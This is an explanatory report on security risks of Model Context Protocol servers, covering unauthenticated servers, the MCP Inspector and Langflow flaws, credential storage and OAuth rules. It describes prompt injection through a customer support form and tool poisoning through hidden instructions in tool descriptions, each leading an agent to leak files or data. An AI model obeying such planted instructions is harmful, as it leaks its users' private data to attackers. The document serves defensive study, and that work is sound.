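# Security risks of tool-connecting protocols for AI agents: how classic server flaws affect MCP servers

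## How agents reach tools and data through MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications discover and use outside tools and data sources. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 and handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Applications built on large language models use MCP to read files, query databases, send email and run programs. An AI agent is a model that works in this way, choosing an action, reading the result and then choosing the next action.

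MCP servers are the programs that offer these tools and carry out the calls. Most are ordinary networked software with the usual weaknesses, such as missing logins, stolen credentials, leaked data, outages, and malware. But a language model reads whatever a server returns and may act on it, so a flaw in one server can affect work that doesn't otherwise involve that server.

### Why the protocol exists

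A language model by itself only produces text. To connect one to a calendar or a database, developers at first wrote separate code by hand for each pairing. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) calls this the M × N problem, because M models and N data sources need up to M × N connectors. Ten applications and fifty services, for example, could need 500. If each application and service implements one shared protocol instead, the total falls to M + N, or 60.

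OpenAI partly addressed this in June 2023 with a feature called function calling. Willison (2023) described the loop in *OpenAI*, a blog note on the announcement. The developer sends the model a structured description of one or more functions. If the model determines that one of them would help, it returns a structured request for that function. The developer's code, not the model, then runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which continues from there. OpenAI's plug-ins packaged tools in a standard form, but both features used OpenAI's own formats, so a ChatGPT plug-in did not work with competing assistants. Gaire and colleagues note that plug-in systems of this kind locked developers into one vendor.

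Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) justifies the new standard on the grounds that every new data source needed its own custom connector. MCP kept the loop of function calling but moved the function out of the developer's code into a separate program that any compatible application can use. This creates a security risk because the function often comes from a stranger, whereas developers using function calling usually wrote the functions themselves or at least chose the code.

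Anthropic launched the protocol with a specification, development kits, ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, and support for servers on the user's own machine. According to the timeline in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), support for remote servers and the first rules for authorising access to them followed in March 2025.

The two maintainers also report that developers downloaded MCP's software development kits, the code libraries for building clients and servers, more than 700 million times in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, compared with just over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose proxy for use, since automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but other measures also suggest that use is growing. By August 2026, tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level, according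 to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), which doesn't give the underlying count. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says the company's own directory has over 950 servers, which millions of people use every day.

The number of servers is harder to determine. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) cites an analysis of 67,057 registry entries and a count by the internet-scanning company Censys of more than 21,000 publicly accessible endpoints by May 2026. Padilla's own scans in July confirmed only 640 production servers, and 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later. These numbers measure different things. A registry can list packages that nobody runs, and internet scans cannot detect servers on laptops or inside company networks.

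MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while a separate protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to each other so that one can hand work to another. Gaire and colleagues treat the two as complementary, with MCP as the lower tier, where tools run, and A2A as a standard for coordination above it.

### One tool call, step by step

For example, a salesperson might run a sales agent in a desktop application and connect it to three MCP servers. The customer-records server looks up and changes accounts. The document server reads and writes files in a folder of price lists and contracts on the salesperson's laptop. The email server reads the salesperson's inbox and sends messages. Such a set-up is ordinary, and *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a similar one in which a product manager connects an agent to a data warehouse, email, a customer support system and two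 project trackers.

In MCP, the desktop application is the host. It runs the model and controls which servers the model may use. The host contains one MCP client for each server, and each client connects only to its own server. The sales agent therefore has one host, three clients and three servers.

Suppose the salesperson asks the agent to send a customer an offer to renew its contract. Following the walk-through in the official documentation from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, the exchange runs like this:

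1. Each client asks its server for a list of tools. For every tool the server returns a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a formal statement of the inputs it accepts.
2. The host merges the three lists into one and gives it to the model. The descriptions are now part of the model's context, meaning the text from which it works.
3. The model compares the salesperson's request with the descriptions and writes out a call: the name of the lookup tool on the customer-records server, with the customer's name as the input.
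4. The host intercepts the call, may ask the salesperson to approve it, and routes it through the right client to the server.
5. The server runs the lookup against the customer database and returns the record.
6. The host adds the record to the context. The model reads it and writes the next call, perhaps to the document server for the current price and then to the email server to send the offer.

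Until July 2026, the client and server first completed a handshake and set up a session; now each request carries everything the server needs to process it. The list of tools can also change while the agent is working. A server can notify clients that its tools have changed, and the client will typically fetch the new list, so the model may read a different tool description from the one the user saw earlier.

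Step 4 is where a person can intervene, and the protocol leaves it to the host to allow this. In the specification's page on tools, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) describe tools as "model-controlled" and write that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call. In standards language, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation, not a requirement, so a host that never asks for approval still complies. Gaire and colleagues report that this approval is the main defence against harmful actions by agents, and often the only one.

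Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The customer-records server, for example, receives a name to look up and nothing about the emails. But the model's context holds the customer's record, the price list and the inbox together, and the model can copy anything from it into a call to any server. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog points out that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the session as a whole. An email server on its own can leak only email, but when the session also includes a customer-records server, it can be used to leak the customer list too.

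### Local and remote servers

The host starts a local (stdio) server as a program on the user's machine and exchanges text with it over standard input and output. A remote (HTTP) server is a web service that typically serves many clients at once.

| | Local (stdio) server | Remote (HTTP) server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts it | The host, on the user's machine | An operator, on a cloud platform or company server |
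| Who can reach it | The host that started it | Anyone with a network route to it, unless the server checks who is calling |
| Whose permissions it has | The user's | Those of the operator's account, plus any access its users have granted |
| In the sales example | Document server | Customer-records and email servers |

Neither form is safer in every respect. Padilla describes a local server as running under the user's identity, inheriting the user's files and process environment, and being unreachable from other networks. The document server can therefore open anything the salesperson can, even outside the folder its makers intended, unless its own code or the operating system restricts it. An attacker who cannot contact the server directly can still attack it through its package, since people mostly install local servers from the public registries for JavaScript and Python code, or through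 the input that the model passes to it.

Padilla notes that popular cloud platforms give each new service a public address and do not require a login, so anyone on the internet can list and call a remote server's tools unless the developer adds an access check. A breach is also likely to affect more people. An attacker who takes over the customer-records server may get the data of every company that uses it, rather than the one salesperson's laptop they would get through the document server. Some operators avoid using a public address. In July 2026, Anthropic was previewing "tunnels" that connect its Claude models to servers inside a private network.

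### What an attacker gains from a server

Of the things an attacker can take from an MCP server, credentials are the easiest to use elsewhere. The email server needs to prove that it may read the salesperson's inbox, usually with an access token, a string that lets whoever holds it use a service within stated limits. An attacker may also get data such as customer records, contracts and mail. The server may also be able to reach internal databases and addresses that outsiders cannot, including, on a cloud machine, the internal service that issues the machine's own credentials.

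Many servers can also run programs, sometimes because of a bug and sometimes by design. Across the confirmed servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that can execute shell commands (instructions typed directly to the operating system). These programs run with the server's privileges, which may cover local files, environment variables, secrets and the network, according to *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a framework for scoring the risk of open-source servers.

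An ordinary web server could hold all of this, but it would not normally influence what a model reads next. Each result from an MCP server goes into the agent's context and can steer later calls, which is why Padilla calls a compromised server an "amplifier". Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes November 2026 changes that also let a server publish skills, which are written guidance for longer pieces of work. Claude loads skills when it needs them, and they update with the server. This is useful when the server is trustworthy, but it also lets whoever controls the server send the model instructions through an official route.

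### Five classic harms, and two attacks on the model

Five kinds of harm are familiar from other networked software:

- Unauthorised access: someone uses a server or one of its tools without the right to do so, as when a stranger finds the address of the customer-records server and starts looking up accounts.
- Credential compromise: an attacker obtains a password, key or access token and can act as its owner until somebody cancels it.
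- Data breach: private information reaches people who should not have it. This can happen through theft or by accident.
- Denial of service: legitimate users cannot use a server because something has crashed it or exhausted its capacity. The cause may be an attacker, or an agent stuck in a loop of repeated calls.
- Malware: software that its makers wrote to harm whoever runs it. An MCP server package can be malware and still do the job it advertises.

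One harm often leads to another. For example, if a server doesn't require a login, a stranger can call a tool, find a key in its reply, and use that key to open the database.

The server flaws that lead to these harms work much as they do on other servers. *MCPGuard* (2025) argues that classic web vulnerabilities apply equally to remote MCP servers because they expose functions over HTTP, just as a website's back end does. An MCP server differs from a website in its inputs, which a model composes from whatever it has read. Servers often pass these inputs directly to the underlying tool. An attacker may therefore be able to influence what the server receives without having access to it.

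Prompt injection and tool poisoning are a different type of attack because they work on the model and need no flaw in the server's code. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in material the model will read, intending the model to follow it as an instruction. Suppose a customer fills in a support form and includes a line telling any AI assistant to forward the contracts folder to an outside address. The customer-records server stores the line and correctly returns it to a user who is allowed to see it. The model may then obey the line, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

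Tool poisoning hides the instruction in a tool's description rather than in fetched content. The description arrives with the list of tools, before the salesperson has asked for anything, and it can affect how the model uses tools on other servers even if the model never calls the poisoned one. The attacker needs more access than for an injection, which anyone who can write to the sales team can attempt, because tool poisoning requires control of the server, its package or its description. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists the two attacks separately because the defences differ. A host can check descriptions for hidden commands before the model sees them. Fetched content may be new at every call, so the paper proposes that the host isolate it from the rest of the context.

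Researchers disagree about how much of this is new. Padilla holds that poisoned descriptions have no direct counterpart in web security. According to the March 2026 post on the protocol's blog, a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted shell access leak data, whether the tool came through MCP or was part of the host from the start, and MCP only makes such combinations easier to put together. These views can both be true. Hidden instructions are new to server security because, unlike a missing login, they work only if a model reads them, but they are not specific to MCP.

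## Unauthorised access: servers released without authentication, from November 2024

Many MCP servers don't check who is calling them, so an attacker can use their tools without breaking in. Unauthorised access was the first of the five harms to become possible, because the original specification did not require a login.

### A protocol designed for the user's own machine

The first version of the MCP specification, dated November 5, 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a tool for local integrations.

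Leaving out the login is reasonable for a local server. Only the host that started the server calls it, and the user could already open the same files, so a password between host and server would protect very little.

This reasoning fails once the server accepts requests over a network, because requests from the owner's host can't be distinguished from a stranger's without authentication. Suppose the company in the sales example moves the document server from the salesperson's laptop to a cloud machine so that the whole team can use it, and nobody adds a login. Anyone on the internet could then call the server, even though its code hasn't changed.

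A developer can also expose a server to the network by accident. A server listens for connections on one or more of the machine's network interfaces, such as Wi-Fi, wired Ethernet or "loopback", which only programs on the same machine can use. If the listening address is 127.0.0.1, the server uses only loopback, but if it is 0.0.0.0, the server listens on every interface. Both settings work when the developer tests the server from the same laptop, so the mistake is easy to miss. With 0.0.0.0, anyone on the same office or café network may be able to connect, and if the server runs on a cloud machine with a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet may be able to as well. In *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, a blog post on securing MCP servers, Trent (2026) lists this setting among the convenient defaults that expose servers, and recommends loopback unless the operator has a deliberate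 reason to do otherwise and a firewall in place.

Open MCP servers are also easier to misuse than most open web services. Someone usually has to work out what an unfamiliar web service does and what inputs it takes, but an MCP server provides this information on request because models need it. Padilla points out that the specification doesn't require authentication for this request either.

In March 2025, a revision of the specification introduced rules based on OAuth, the web standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without handing over a password. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from then on for HTTP-based authentication, while Padilla describes it as optional. These descriptions are compatible because a remote server that authorises its callers should follow the specification's rules, but an operator can still run a server that lets everyone in.

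Padilla argues that the lack of authentication is a structural problem and that it would be wrong to blame careless developers. According to the study, the documentation for MCP's development kits offers nothing that enforces authentication by default on network-facing servers, and the usual command for creating a new server produces an HTTP server without a login. The developer then uploads it to a hosting platform, which gives it a public address. A server can therefore become public without anyone having to decide against a login. Padilla compares MCP with the search engine Elasticsearch and the database Redis, which both originally shipped with network access open by default, leaving a very large number of installations to secure afterwards. The study recommends reversing the default, so that a new HTTP server requires OAuth until its developer explicitly turns it off. This would help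 with new servers, but operators would still have to fix the ones already running.

### How a web page could reach MCP Inspector

Keeping everything on the developer's own machine doesn't fully solve the problem. MCP Inspector, Anthropic's open-source tool for testing and debugging MCP servers, had a flaw that let a malicious website run programs on a developer's computer. Security researchers published the flaw in June 2025.

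Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes the tool as a web interface, which the developer opens in a browser, and a small proxy server that passes messages between the interface and the MCP server under test. Testing a local server involves starting it as a program, which a web page cannot do, so the interface sends the proxy a command and the proxy runs it.

The proxy did not check where these commands came from. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, versions of the Inspector before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the interface and the proxy. This matters because the Inspector's own interface is not the only code that can contact the proxy. A browser runs code from every site its user visits, and that code can contact the proxy because it runs on the same machine.

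Browsers do have some protection against this. Code from one site generally can't read replies from another, and browser makers have tried to restrict public websites from contacting private addresses. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25442 · Unknown · Mcp Inspector* (2025) describes an attack that gets around both by combining two weaknesses:

- Cross-site request forgery: a web page makes the visitor's browser send a request to some other service. The page may be unable to read the reply, but here it doesn't need to, because the proxy has already run the command.
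- "0.0.0.0 Day": a browser flaw involving the same address that means "every interface" to a program listening for connections. When a web page sent a request to that address, it could arrive at the visitor's own machine, and the browser's restrictions on private addresses didn't cover it.

An attack would therefore work only if a developer had the Inspector running and opened a malicious page in a browser. The page's code sends the proxy a command, and the proxy runs the attacker's chosen program with the developer's permissions, which is known as remote code execution. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-49596 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and scores 9.4 out of 10 for severity on the standard CVSS scale.

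Lumelsky (2025), of Oligo Security, warned in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* that attackers could use the flaw to steal data, install backdoors and move to other machines on the network. Researchers at Tenable, another security company, also published an account of discovering the flaw. Oligo's report mentions DNS rebinding as another way to attack. Attackers change the address behind their own domain name after the victim has loaded the page, so the browser treats the local service as part of the attackers' site.

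Inspector users could fix the flaw by updating to version 0.14.1. A local service like this should require a secret that its own interface has and other websites don't, and should reject requests that originate from other sites. Listening only on loopback prevents attackers from reaching the proxy over a network, where, as Recorded Future notes, they could send it commands without needing a web page. However, it doesn't stop malicious requests from a browser on the same machine.

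An ordinary stdio server isn't exposed in this way because it opens no network port. A server that accepts HTTP requests needs authentication whether it runs remotely or on the user's machine.

### How many servers have no login

Large surveys from 2025 could not show how common open servers were. Padilla notes that one analysed source code in 1,899 repositories, another analysed registry entries, and neither contacted live servers. This is a serious limitation because whether a server requires a login often depends on how its operator configured it. Two studies from 2026 did contact live servers, but they reported very different headline figures.

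Zhou and colleagues used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines and services on the internet, to look for traces of MCP, such as the names of its message types. They excluded ordinary web pages and duplicate combinations of internet address and port, which left 28,715 candidates. They sent each candidate the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that replied in the protocol's format. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

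Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) used a static token or API key, a fixed string that the caller includes with each request. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, though often with flaws.

These figures count addresses, and one operator may have several. When the researchers looked more closely at 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they excluded 387 as redundant, such as copies of the same deployment. If open servers are duplicated at a similar rate, there are considerably fewer than 3,233 separate open services. The researchers also found 32 cases that required no authentication, so a server can advertise OAuth without enforcing it.

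The harm an open server can cause depends on what it gives access to. Zhou and colleagues inspected a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was connected to a company's customer-relationship system, like the customer-records server in the sales example. Its operators had meant it to be internal but had mistakenly left out authentication, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the flaw to the affected party, and it was assigned CVE-2025-61510. In describing the check, they don't say how many servers they inspected, so their findings can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

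Padilla's August 2026 study covers fewer servers but tests them in more depth. Padilla searched for servers using eleven sources, including records of website certificates, code-hosting sites, package registries, MCP directories and internet scanners. Four searches between July 15 and July 24, each contacting up to 4,110 addresses, confirmed 640 different servers in total. A second program then audited 414 of these, checking for authentication and calling the servers' tools with test inputs to observe the results. Padilla filed 68 vulnerability reports from this work, some for injection flaws in the servers' code.

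Padilla's main finding on authentication was that 380 of the 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Padilla also reports that the 687 tools offering shell execution had no authentication requirement. Padilla identified these tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. Because a single server may offer several such tools, the number of servers rated critical, which Padilla describes as those with unauthenticated shell execution, is probably more informative. The study rated 41 of the 464 servers confirmed on July 21 as critical, or about 9%. An attacker needs no further flaw to execute code remotely on such a server, because the tool is designed to run commands.

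Padilla attributes the disappearance of 41.6% of servers within three days to short-lived deployments, such as test servers that run only during an automated build, and to laptops going on and offline. This seems plausible, but the scan itself may also be part of the explanation. The number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464 between the second and third runs and then fell to 296 in the fourth, while the list of candidates grew by only about 13% and then 4%. Swings that large suggest that some runs missed servers. Critical servers disappeared less often, with 9 of 41 gone by the last run. Padilla suspects that this is because they support real work, but with so few servers that is only a guess.

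Attackers have less time to find a short-lived server, but its problems are also harder to fix. A researcher may be unable to warn the owner before the server goes offline, and the same code may later reappear at a new address.

The studies' main figures are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | Servers in the count | What they lacked | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | Any authentication | 40.55% |
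| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | OAuth | 69.55% |
| Padilla | 464 servers confirmed on July 21 | Any credential requirement when someone calls a tool | 23% (106 servers) |
| Padilla | 414 audited servers | OAuth | 91.8% |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the difference between having no OAuth and having no authentication. A server that requires an API key lacks OAuth but isn't open to everyone. In discussing the results, Padilla calls 91.8% the rate of unauthenticated servers, which is misleading because only 106 of the 464 servers in the July 21 run exposed tools without requiring a credential.

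Padilla's selection of servers also inflates the 91.8% figure. The audit excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, so the percentage leaves out many of the better-protected servers. This makes 91.8% a poor estimate for MCP servers in general, and the 23% figure may be too high for the same reason. However, Padilla found that the static tokens in the reported cases were often predictable or even empty, so some servers that appear to require a credential are effectively open.

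It is less clear why Zhou and colleagues found a larger share of completely open servers than Padilla did. The two studies drew on different sources, ran at different times and used different tests. Padilla's count concerns what happens when someone calls a tool, whereas Zhou and colleagues' script worked from the opening exchange, which some servers may answer freely before asking for credentials later. Taking the two studies together, I estimate that perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of the servers these scans can find let strangers use their tools.

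Neither study covers local stdio servers or servers inside company networks. Trent suggests that operators check their own servers directly by requesting the list of tools from each internal address without credentials and treating any successful reply as a security problem.

### Langflow's automatic login

A server can have a working login system and still give unauthorised users access. The best-documented example from 2026 is Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows. Langflow acts as an MCP server when it offers its workflows, or "flows", as tools to other AI applications. IBM handles reports of its security flaws.

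Langflow's automatic login setting signs visitors in as a superuser, an account with full administrative control, without asking for a password. This is convenient for trying the software on a laptop, but the setting was on by default through version 1.12.8, even though a note in the code warned that only development environments should use it. Anyone who put Langflow on a network without changing the setting gave every visitor administrative control.

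IBM published a series of flaws related to this between July and October 2026:

| Date of bulletin | Flaw | What someone without an account could do | Version with IBM's fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2 | CVE-2026-9103 | Obtain a superuser token | 1.10.1 |
| July 2 | CVE-2026-9198 | Obtain a superuser token and use it to run code | 1.10.1 |
| August 21 | CVE-2026-18891 | Run flows and read sensitive information | 1.11.2 |
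| October 28 | CVE-2026-93680 | Bypass authentication | 1.13.0 |
| October 28 | CVE-2026-110186 | Run code on the server | 1.13.0 |

The token in the first of these flaws lasted for 365 days, according to IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026), so an attacker who obtained one could keep using it long afterwards. Langflow's settings for requests from other websites were also too permissive. IBM warned that a malicious site could use them to steal a token through a visitor's browser, much as a site could reach MCP Inspector. In a separate bulletin on the same day, IBM (2026) explained how an attacker could take full control of a default installation by combining automatic login with a code-checking function that executed the code it received.

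The August flaw was in Langflow's MCP connection itself. Each MCP project in Langflow has an authentication setting, and the default is "none". When a component called MCP Composer was on, Langflow did not require an API key for projects with that default, and it treated callers who gave no identity as the superuser. IBM's *Security Bulletin* of August 21 attributes the flaw to an incomplete earlier repair. The missing check would have done much less damage if anonymous callers had received an account with few permissions.

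The October bulletin covered every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8. IBM gave both flaws that required no account a severity score of 9.8. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), IBM described one flaw as remote code execution through MCP "tool enumeration" (listing a server's tools) and another as an incomplete fix to the automatic login control. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, confirms the versions and scores and notes that the bulletin gives only brief descriptions.

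Listing tools doesn't normally run any code, so these descriptions don't explain how an attacker could run code. Trent's explanation is that the earlier fixes shortened the life of the superuser token but still let anonymous visitors obtain one. An attacker could use the resulting session to reach Langflow's MCP connection, find the tools for creating flows, and build a flow containing a Python component, which Langflow would then run. If Trent is right, running that component is an ordinary feature of Langflow, and the main failure is that a stranger could get an administrator's session.

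It isn't fully clear which installations were vulnerable. The Hacker News reports that IBM doesn't say whether turning off automatic login would have protected a server. A public module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, can connect to Langflow's MCP address without credentials and list the tools, but it doesn't run code. The module's developer tested it with automatic login on and gives a narrower range of affected versions than IBM does.

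Attackers have exploited at least some of Langflow's flaws. In August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2026-9198, the July flaw that allowed code execution, to its catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers have exploited. The two critical October flaws were not in the catalogue as of October 30.

Version 1.13.0, released on October 22, turned automatic login off by default. IBM offered no workaround for operators who couldn't upgrade. Upgrading doesn't cancel credentials that an attacker has already copied, so Cornelißen advises operators whose servers were open to the internet to replace the model provider and database keys stored there.

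Servers that require a login can still fail to restrict what each user can do. Another flaw, made public on December 3, affects Langflow through version 1.13.0. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), an attacker needs an account but could bypass its limits and read or alter data, because Langflow did not properly separate users' storage from the storage for flows. Operators need version 1.13.1 or later to fix the flaw.

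## Stolen and misused credentials: login rules added from March 2025

An MCP server usually handles two sets of credentials. Callers may need one to use the server, and the server needs others to use the services behind it. In the sales example, the email server might require a token from the salesperson's desktop application, and it needs a second credential from the mail provider to read the inbox. A thief can use the token to access the email server, or the second credential to access the mail provider directly.

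The OAuth rules of March 2025 cover the first set of credentials, and MCP's maintainers have revised those rules three times since. The second set depends largely on what each outside service supports, and many servers still use permanent keys kept in ordinary files.

### Why servers collect keys, and where they keep them

Services such as mail providers and databases need to know whose account a request concerns before they answer it. OAuth handles this with access tokens that can expire quickly and cover only certain actions, such as reading mail but not sending it. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) points out that many services people want to connect don't support OAuth, so the MCP server asks the user for an API key instead. These keys generally work until someone cancels them, and they often allow far more than the server needs. A thief who copies a key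 might be able to do anything the account can do for years, rather than only read mail for an hour, as with a short-lived, read-only token.

Trail of Bits, a security company, found that keys reach servers in two main ways. The host may read the key from a configuration file and pass it to the server as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. On macOS, every user and program on the machine could read the file that Anthropic's Claude Desktop used for this. Or the user may type the key into the chat, and the model passes it to the server. The key then stays in the conversation history, which the coding assistants Cursor and Windsurf saved in files that every user and program could also read. These findings date from April 2025, and the companies may have changed the file permissions since.

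An attacker only needs to read a file to steal a key stored like this. Malware can search the usual locations, a bug in an unrelated program may expose the file, and a backup tool may copy it to the cloud. Write access also helps an attacker. One server for the design tool Figma saved the user's token in a file that other users could change on some systems. An attacker could replace the token with one for their own Figma account, and the victim might then save confidential designs to that account without noticing.

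*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) is the best available survey of how MCP servers get their credentials. Skverer's team at the security company Astrix collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub and had a language model read each one's README, the page that explains how to install and use the software. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. Roughly 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and for 26.4% the model could not identify the type. Among the identified cases, static keys and tokens outnumbered OAuth by about six to one.

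These figures are approximate. About 30% of the downloaded repositories were not real MCP servers, which would leave about 3,600. The team favoured popular repositories, and a README describes how the developer expects people to install a server, which may differ from what they do. Astrix also sells products for managing credentials. Still, the gap between static keys and OAuth is probably too wide for these problems to reverse.

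The survey also found that servers took 79% of API keys from environment variables. This follows MCP's rules, under which local servers should get credentials "from the environment". The main weakness is that the host often fills the variable from an unencrypted file. Trail of Bits recommends the encrypted credential stores built into Windows and macOS, and Astrix released a tool that fetches the key from an online vault each time the server starts. Both approaches keep the key out of unencrypted files, but they don't make it expire sooner or limit what it can be used for.

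GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub pages. The company confirmed that 2,117 of them worked, which is probably an undercount because it can't test every type of secret automatically. Of the working secrets, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings, which typically contain a database's address and password (GitGuardian, *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, 2026). GitGuardian partly blames popular set-up guides, which tell users to paste keys into MCP configuration files.

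Developers also publish their own keys by mistake. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025), a study of how MCP servers use cryptography, found a working key for Google's Gemini models in the code of a server for editing spreadsheets. Anyone who downloaded the server could run up charges on the developer's account.

### Logging in to a remote server with OAuth

OAuth avoids giving the host a permanent key. When the salesperson first connects the desktop application to the email server, the process involves the user, the client, the MCP server and an authorisation server, or login server, which checks who the user is and issues tokens. The company that runs the MCP server may also run the authorisation server or use a separate service.

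Zhou and colleagues divide the process into three phases. The first is discovery and registration:

1. The client contacts the email server without a token. The server refuses the request and replies with the address of a document that names its login server.
2. The client reads that document, and then the login server's own description of its addresses and features.
3. The client obtains a client ID, which identifies the application to the login server. The login server associates the ID with one or more redirect addresses, where it may send the result of a login.

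The second phase is authorisation:

4. The client opens the salesperson's browser at the login server. The link contains the client ID, the redirect address, the permissions the client wants and some values used for later checks.
5. The salesperson logs in and approves the request. The desktop application never receives the password.
6. The login server sends the browser to the redirect address with an authorisation code, a temporary string that the client can exchange for a token.

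The last phase is token exchange:

7. The client sends the code directly to the login server and receives an access token. It may also get a refresh token, which it can use to obtain new access tokens later without asking the salesperson to log in again.
8. The client includes the access token in every request to the email server, and the server checks it each time.

The code in step 6 travels through the browser, where a malicious page or program has more chances to intercept it. The login server therefore makes the code usable only once, and a well-designed server also requires further proof before exchanging it for a token.

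Many servers need a second login inside this one. A server for the note-taking service Notion, for example, must get Notion's permission to read the user's notes. It sends the browser to Notion, the user approves, and Notion issues a token to the MCP server. The server keeps this token and issues a different one to the client. It must track which Notion login belongs to which client's request, and a mistake can give one person's access to someone else. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in detail, 81 (68%) used a second login like this.

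### What each check protects

The safety of the process depends on several checks, each of which ties two parts of it together:

| Check | What it ties together | What can happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redirect address | The client ID and the place that receives the code | An attacker has the code sent to their own site |
| State value | The browser's return and the login that the client started | An attacker's page inserts a different login into the user's session |
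| PKCE | The code and the client that requested it | Anyone who intercepts the code can exchange it for a token |
| Intended audience | The access token and one MCP server | A server that receives the token can use it on another server |
| Issuer | The reply and the login server that the client chose | The client sends one login server's code to another |

The state value is a random string that the client puts in the link and should get back unchanged. The client discards any reply with the wrong string, because that reply comes from a login the client didn't start.

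In PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), the client makes up a new secret for each login. In step 4 the client sends only a hash of the secret, a scrambled version from which nobody can feasibly work out the original. In step 7 it sends the secret itself. The login server hashes it, compares the two results, and issues a token only if they match. Desktop applications need this because anyone can download the application and extract a permanent password stored in it.

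PKCE proves only that whoever exchanges the code also started the login. It doesn't help if the attacker started the login and tricked the user into completing it, because the attacker has the secret needed to exchange the code. Several of the attacks below work this way.

### How the rules changed from March 2025 to July 2026

| Revision | Main changes | Weakness addressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | OAuth for remote servers, with PKCE for all clients | No common rules for logging in |
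| June 2025 | Clients must state which server a token is for | A malicious server could reuse tokens elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves with a web document and request permissions gradually | Anonymous registration and overly broad tokens |
| July 2026 | Clients check which login server replied and keep credentials for each one separate | Clients could send codes or credentials to the wrong login server |

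Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the first set of rules, required PKCE and encrypted connections. For the two-login arrangement, it required an MCP server to check that the outside service's token was still valid before accepting its own token. In its main example, the MCP server was also the login server, although developers could separate the two.

The June revision made the division clearer. An MCP server checks tokens and tells clients which login server issues them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), the revision also required clients to name the intended server, or audience, when requesting a token, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens. Suppose the salesperson connects to a malicious server that uses the same login server as the customer-records server. The client sends a token with each request, so the malicious server receives one.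 If the token doesn't specify an audience, the malicious server can present it to the customer-records server and read the accounts. Specifying the audience allows the customer-records server to reject a token meant for another server. This protection works only if the login server supports audiences and the honest server checks them.

The November and July revisions dealt largely with how clients register. Parecki (2025), an editor of the OAuth 2.1 standard, explains that a developer usually visits a service's website, registers an application and receives a client ID. This is practical when an application works with a few large services. In MCP, however, a user can paste the address of any server into any client, and the developers of the client and server may never have heard of each other.

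The March rules therefore recommended dynamic client registration. The client sends its name and redirect address to a public registration page, and the login server automatically returns a client ID. Anyone can do this, including an attacker. *Model Context Protocol's Client Registration*, a post by the maintainers, also lists practical problems: each installation of the same application may create a new database entry, a client has no good way to learn that its ID has expired, and an attacker can flood the page with requests. The name is also unverified, so a malicious program can register as "Claude Desktop" and appear under that name when the login server asks the user for consent.

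Client ID Metadata Documents, one of the November changes listed in Model Context Protocol (2025), replace the registration page. The client's developer publishes a short document with the application's name and permitted redirect addresses, and the document's web address serves as the client ID. The login server fetches the document when needed. An attacker can still publish a document that uses the name Claude Desktop, but not on Anthropic's domain, so the login server can show the user the document's domain or accept only domains it trusts.

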